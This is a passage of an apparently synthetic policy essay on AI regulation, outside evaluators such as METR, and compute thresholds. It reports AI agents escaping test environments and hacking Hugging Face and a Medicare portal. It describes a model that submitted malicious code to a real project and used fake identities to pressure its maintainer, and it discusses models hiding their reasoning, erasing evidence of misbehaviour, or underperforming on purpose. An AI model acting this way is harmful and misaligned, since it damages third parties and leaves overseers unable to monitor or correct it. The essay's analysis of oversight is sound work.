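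Small penalties can still work when compliance costs little. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report costs a large developer very little, and few companies would openly break the law to save that amount. But the million-dollar cap is too low to deter violations of the one expensive duty in SB 53, which is to follow the framework when that means delaying a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the final law's penalties with those in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a training run that cost $1 billion.

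### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026, accusing the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California had served a subpoena in October.

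The older laws probably appealed to Bonta because they offer better remedies. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas he is asking the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the misconduct, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. He also avoids arguing about whether the attack was a "critical safety incident".

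Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety, and that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not secured. In the complaint, he writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both sides may be right, since OpenAI can be at fault even if every other developer has the same problem.

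The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, 80 of them would cost OpenAI's two named entities $400,000 together. If the court instead counts each consumer who saw a misleading statement about safety, a million Californians would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each entity. California's courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

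The nuisance claim is less predictable. California's courts accepted a similar claim against makers of lead paint, but that case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. No court has yet ruled on any part of Bonta's complaint. If it takes as long as the paint case, the models in question will be out of use long before a judgment, though a judge could order some changes while the case continues.

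At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbots' harm to children and other users. Those suits concern a product on sale, while Bonta's is more unusual because it would restrain how a developer tests models internally.

### The EU and the exemption for research

So far the Commission has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests. A company that gives misleading answers to these requests can be fined for that alone.

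The companies' most likely defence is that the Act does not apply. According to the copy of the text in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in use for those purposes. Most of the summer's incidents happened in tests. A Commission official responded in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

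The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. Under the Act, a model is on the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion is meant for deliberate trials, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents in a sealed environment.

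The Commission has two better arguments. First, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale, and that duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. Second, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one released and one unreleased. If the released model was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for unreleased models would not obviously protect it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a modified version.

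If the companies win, the EU law, which has the strongest penalty of the three, will offer little protection against accidents in testing. California's SB 53 covers these accidents more clearly, since it defines catastrophic risk to include a model's development, storage and use, and requires developers to plan for models that evade oversight inside the company.

Political pressure may also weaken the Commission's ability to deter developers. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and any fine in this case would fall on two of them. A developer that expects the US government to get its fine reduced or delayed will assign a lower value to S in the deterrence condition, regardless of the fine Article 101 allows.

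### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had decided against an AI law. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards and said it would rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. After the breach of the Medicare portal, the government began preparing tougher rules, Information Age reported in November. These rules are still only planned and give officials no new powers yet.

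Existing law fits the case badly. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to have intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have done so. The Privacy Act requires the organisation holding the data, here the government, to tell people about serious breaches, but it doesn't require the intruder to report them. So OpenAI could wait until September to tell Australia about a breach in June without clearly breaking a duty to report it.

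The Privacy Act allows penalties of A$50 million or more for serious interference with privacy, but a regulator would first have to show that the agent collected personal information and that OpenAI was responsible for what it did. A rule requiring developers to promptly warn anyone whose systems their agents have entered would be simpler and much easier to enforce than either existing law.

### Federal policy in the United States

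President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without yet replacing them with a federal law. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. As Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out, an executive order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress can.

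Congress could pass a law overriding both state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law in that case. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed such a provision in that year's defence bill, and Congress left it out. No federal statute had displaced either state's law by early December 2026. Both laws also let the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

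According to the *Mail & Guardian*, the executive order of June 2026 supported AI and showed concern for security, but rejected "overly burdensome regulation". That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Federal policy has therefore imposed few general rules but, in that instance, restricted one company severely. Developers can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an order like this if it comes without warning.

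Much of what the White House announced in the autumn has no legal force over developers. The Accord is voluntary, and the Super Intelligence Force can only study and recommend. The White House declared that reporting security incidents was "not optional", but no federal statute specifically imposes that duty on AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission's investigations do have legal force, because the agency can demand documents under a law that Congress passed in 1914. Export controls also have legal force, though lawyers dispute how broadly they apply.

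In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas, which would let Congress compel testimony from executives who have so far chosen what to disclose. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

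## Outside evaluators and auditors

Fines, court orders and subpoenas all depend on someone finding out what a developer did. Voluntary arrangements do too, since a safety framework reassures the public only if someone can check that the company follows it. The chance of finding out is p in the deterrence condition, and it is close to zero for conduct that nobody outside the company can observe.

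Preparing records for an outside evaluator can help a developer find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three cases in which Claude had got into other people's systems. It had missed a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the overlooked records in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit evaluator. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

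### Testing a model and auditing a company

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and recording what it does. They audit a company's controls by checking whether the company would notice and stop a model that misbehaved. METR's *Updates* lists both kinds of work. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, each before release. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

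Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without breaking out of its test environment, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its break-out rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A developer whose agents carry out ten million tasks a month could still face up to about 30,000 break-outs a month. The developer needs controls to catch those, and someone has to check that the controls work. The Accord gives that job to its external auditors. Test results also depend on how the tester words the questions. Anthropic has warned that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

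### METR's work at Anthropic

An outside evaluation starts with an agreement on what the evaluator may see and publish. In autumn 2026, METR worked at Anthropic under three different sets of terms.

| | October review | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What METR could see** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, a private risk report and interviews with staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
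| **What Anthropic could remove** | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information | Material in narrowly defined categories |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

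Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", that the misalignment it knew of would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably contain most of what remained. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

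This verdict is reassuring but will not last long, because it depends on the models' weakness, and METR's next study found that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR staff carried out that study between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and read internal figures on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

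The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

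The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found such answers hard to interpret, understandably, since research at the company had sped up by far less than a factor of 12. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. A team with less access might well have settled on one of those earlier explanations.

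Outsiders cannot retrace most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give rivals a road map.

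McCandlish's second reason is good, because a published recipe for faster AI research would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the company that made the redactions was about to sell shares to the public, and his two reasons cover much the same material. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. But it had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Regulators could also read the evidence under a duty of secrecy, which would still keep it from competitors.

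The most telling result of access to the private risk report was a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Doubling the pace is one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so a reader of the public report would have thought the company further from the threshold than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly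 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

Neither study obliged anyone to act. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published the second one, but the company was amending its prospectus at the time anyway, so the study may not have prompted the declaration. METR's influence on what Anthropic writes is easier to establish. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR (2026) also reviewed. In the meantime, the finding did not oblige the company to stop using any model.

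### Britain's state evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside a government department. Its founding document said it was not a regulator. Parliament gave it no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, so it tests what developers choose to show it. When it began, several companies had just agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute do so. Access improved later that year. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to make the companies' commitments binding and give the institute more independence. A year later the government had not introduced a bill.

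Unlike a charity, the institute has the advantage of taxpayer funding and can work with intelligence agencies on tests that involve secret information about weapons. But it also has conflicting interests, because its government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day in February 2025 that they gave the institute its present name.

Testing also carries risks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, in which the model was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After failing at first, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record,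 the model started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. The institute and the company published their findings about three months later, on 23 October.

Anthropic's four earlier incidents also happened in tests that an outside partner had built and a configuration error had connected to the open internet. Evaluators therefore need someone else to check their precautions. A law that let state evaluators demand dangerous models should also make the evaluators liable for what those models do in their care.

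### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the access

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations, with about $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026, and does not accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. The British institute is one of its funders, and METR also has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. These arrangements create much less of a conflict of interest than a fee from the company under review, and losing the free computing would hurt METR less than losing a client would hurt an accountant.

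Evaluators cannot easily replace the access that developers give them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Reuters had previously reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A company that dislikes a review can invite a different reviewer next time. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks companies to use independent evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions, but lets each company choose its own.

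Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects to the evaluators' social ties. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, once a housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and several of its people have links to effective altruism, a movement that also has followers at Anthropic. The article is partisan and identifies no finding that these ties distorted, and METR's reviews have embarrassed Anthropic more than once in 2026. But an evaluator from the same circle may share the company's assumptions and so overlook or exaggerate the same dangers, even if it has no wish to please the company. A second evaluator with a different background would be the natural remedy.

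Companies have fair reasons to be careful about which outsiders they give access to. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it called both incidents near misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

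### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. He says the company told him, orally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

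Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

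OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

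Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute over the dismissals. An employer may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. If Korbak's account is right, it is harder to see why OpenAI would give him nothing in writing. In a letter to the company's safety committees, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to set out how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR, but METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring came out two weeks after their letter, so the company had at least not blocked that work.

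The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

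### What happened with company accounts

Since the 1930s, American law has required public companies to have independent accountants check their books. For most of that time the company's management effectively chose the auditor, and the company always paid. In 2000 Enron, an energy trader, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and its staff shredded documents when investigators began looking into Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

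Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Some KPMG staff then cheated on the inspections by obtaining the Oversight Board's confidential list of audits it planned to inspect and correcting the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

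In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about ten years. The Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. METR faces the same problem when it works from figures supplied by a developer, and the solution is to let evaluators retrieve the records themselves.

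The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-measured some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Anthropic's idea of assigning assessors at random therefore has better support than most proposals about AI.

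### Ways to strengthen the role

The Gujarat experiment and the oversight board both suggest a system of licensed auditors whom a public body would approve, assign and inspect. In its 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR itself advised the government to prepare to require, above some threshold of scale, outside oversight of developers' safety plans. Licensing can go wrong if certification protects developers from legal liability. California's bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would then have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

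A more basic difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the detailed rules accountants use to check a company's books. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publication would let rival companies copy methods that work, bring in scientists who gain nothing from speed, and show which evaluators are good. Her argument is persuasive for the hard scientific questions, but licensed auditors could start with questions that already have factual answers, such as whether a monitoring system was running on a given day or whether a company reported a break-in.

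Embedded evaluators compensate for the shortage of rules by looking at everything. Six METR employees now have desks, laptops and system access at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute any redaction. They are the top of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit in the lowest tier, reviews Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs permission to publish.

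Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors also shows how oversight can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had much of the information and some legal power, but they were slow to force the bank to act. METR's team has no legal power, and people who share an office with the company's staff for years may grow reluctant to accuse them.

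Whistleblower protection costs the least and can bring out problems that evaluators never think to ask about. In a 2024 open letter, described in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, current and former OpenAI employees complained that they lacked such protection and argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". California's SB 53 now protects employees who handle the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a grave danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, the federal government or responsible people inside the company. The act does not list private evaluators, so it might not protect an engineer who took the same concern to METR. Legislators could extend the protection to conversations with licensed evaluators, which would also make it clear to employees whom they may talk to.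 METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and these would be more useful if staff could not lose their jobs over them.

### Models that are harder to watch

All these proposals assume that someone with enough access could see what a model is doing. Evaluators have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading this reasoning.

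An evaluator can still check a company's security, incident records and decisions. But even a team with an employee's access will become less certain about a model's intentions unless researchers find better tools or developers agree to keep the model's reasoning readable, as the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to do. The records may also become less trustworthy. METR warned on 6 October that AI systems could begin to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended that developers treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security.

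## Chips, open models and national borders

METR can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic lets it in. A developer in Beijing has not agreed to such access, and neither has a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented machines. To limit what they do, a government needs something it can control without their help, and most attempts have started with chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governing AI through chips is attractive. Large collections of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse a buyer, inspectors can count both the chips and the operations they perform, and very few companies make them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them for almost nothing. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography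 machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. There are few large buyers too, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to pay for developing a cutting-edge model.

Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much computing a model will take, but it learns what the model can do only later. An H100, Nvidia's standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses some 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days and drawing about 40 megawatts, which any electricity supplier would notice. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips.

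### Two thresholds

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the threshold. The EU had chosen a lower one, 10^25 operations.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **What counts** | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
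| **Effect of crossing it** | The law presumes "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the stricter duties to test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | The model becomes a "frontier model" and its maker a "frontier developer", with duties to publish and report |
| **Models below it** | The Commission can still designate them, for example because of their benchmark results or number of users | No duties |
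| **Who can change it** | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Unlike California's definition, the European threshold is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model that worries it.

### Claude models below California's threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he gave the figure, is mainly about other ways to measure progress. Many of the models used far fewer operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A colleague of Kaplan's confirmed that the figure includes the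 later stages of training, so it is comparable with California's definition. The news surprised many people, partly because Anthropic had said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

Whether an SB 53 duty still applies depends on which of the law's definitions it uses. A company is a frontier developer if it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a single model above the threshold, and nothing in the definition excludes a company whose later models are smaller. It is a large frontier developer if its revenue also passed $500 million in the previous year, as Anthropic's easily did. Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing trends, noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used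 more. If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer.

Most of the duties, however, apply to individual frontier models. Anthropic must publish a safety framework that covers its frontier models and a report when it releases one, and it must send the state confidential summaries of the risks of using them internally. None of these duties apply to a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it escaped and somebody died, the death would not count as a "critical safety incident", because all four definitions of that term require a frontier model. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models.

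The law also prohibits a large frontier developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework, even when the statements concern models that are not frontier models. If Anthropic promised in its framework to test every model and then lied about testing a small one, California could probably sue.

California's incident rule had already proved narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met the reporting threshold. Kaplan's disclosure shows that an incident can fall outside the law because the model took too little computing to train. Outsiders can't easily check this, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to state training compute in their release reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that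 Newsom vetoed, would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power. SB 53 binds only developers, so the state has no supplier records against which to check their figures.

Little has changed in practice yet, since Anthropic publishes safety reports on models that SB 53 may not cover. But it does so by choice, and SB 53 was meant to end the reliance on voluntary reporting. The EU is better placed because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is at nine times its threshold, so the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also extend those duties to a model below the threshold by designating it.

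### What a sixfold gain does to a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve enough each year for developers to reach the same performance with about a sixth of the computing. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, each drawing 1.3 kilowatts with its server and renting for $2 an hour.

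| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations for the same performance** | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| **Chips needed for 90 days** | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| **Power** | 42 megawatts | 7 megawatts | 1.2 megawatts |
| **Rent** | $140 million | $23 million | $4 million |

The compute needed to train a model of this strength would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. After two years, a small company could train one with chips that fit in an ordinary data centre alongside other customers' machines. The sixfold annual efficiency gain is an average with a wide margin of error, and it may not hold for every skill or at every scale. If efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed would still fall below the threshold in just over two years.

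Efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips, which can use the computing they save to build stronger models. The world's supply of computing has also grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts. A fixed computing threshold can therefore cover too many developers as well as too few. In October 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks complained about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat every model above 10^25 operations as frontier. He argued that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

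Sacks and Kaplan are both right about the numbers, but the two problems require opposite corrections. A legislature that wants to regulate only the leaders should raise the threshold as start-ups reach it. A legislature worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, should lower it every year, because a model that gives such help is no safer when a start-up trains it for $4 million. California's legislators wanted to track the frontier and spare smaller companies, but they also defined catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which do not depend on which company is ahead.

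### Company size, capability and other measures

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. That still seems sensible, but the filter now misses some of the models it was meant to find. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, lists which companies to cover as one of California's choices at this early stage. Under the statute, the department that reviews the definitions should prefer ones that outsiders can verify and that developers can use before training to determine whether they are covered.

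Company size meets both requirements. Accountants already check revenue and research spending, and a large developer cannot escape a size test by training ten efficient models instead of one inefficient one. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists training above 10^26 operations as only one of several measures of scale, alongside a valuation above $10 billion, $500 million in yearly AI research spending and more than 500 AI employees. But a size test misses a small company with a dangerous model, and judging by the table, there could be many such companies by 2028.

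Capability is closer to what legislators care about. The initiative would also have a new state commission define a capability threshold (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would base its most severe power on expected harm, blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Greater efficiency does not weaken such a test. But nobody can apply it until the model exists, the result depends on how hard the testers try, and a model may do badly on purpose.

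General benchmark scores are easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that rate continues, a developer that stays seven points behind the leader will reach any given score about six months later. A limit set at that score would restrain the leader first and the others as they reached it.

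In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before it learns to reason at length or use tools. Developers would agree on a series of limits and not pass each one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but opposed relying on it alone, and IT之家 illustrates why with OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

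Compute may be a better measure of what a company is doing than of what a model can do. On 16 November, Governor Newsom's administration recommended making developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations would also let the state cap that amount. Efficiency gains would erode this cap too, but developers cannot avoid a company-wide limit by splitting the work among smaller models. Wiblin argues that they could not escape by leaving the state either, because they cannot move all their researchers in a few months. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* stresses that the recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

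All these measures could work on a company with an office in San Francisco. Models that developers give away are the best evidence that this isn't enough.

### Copies that nobody can recall

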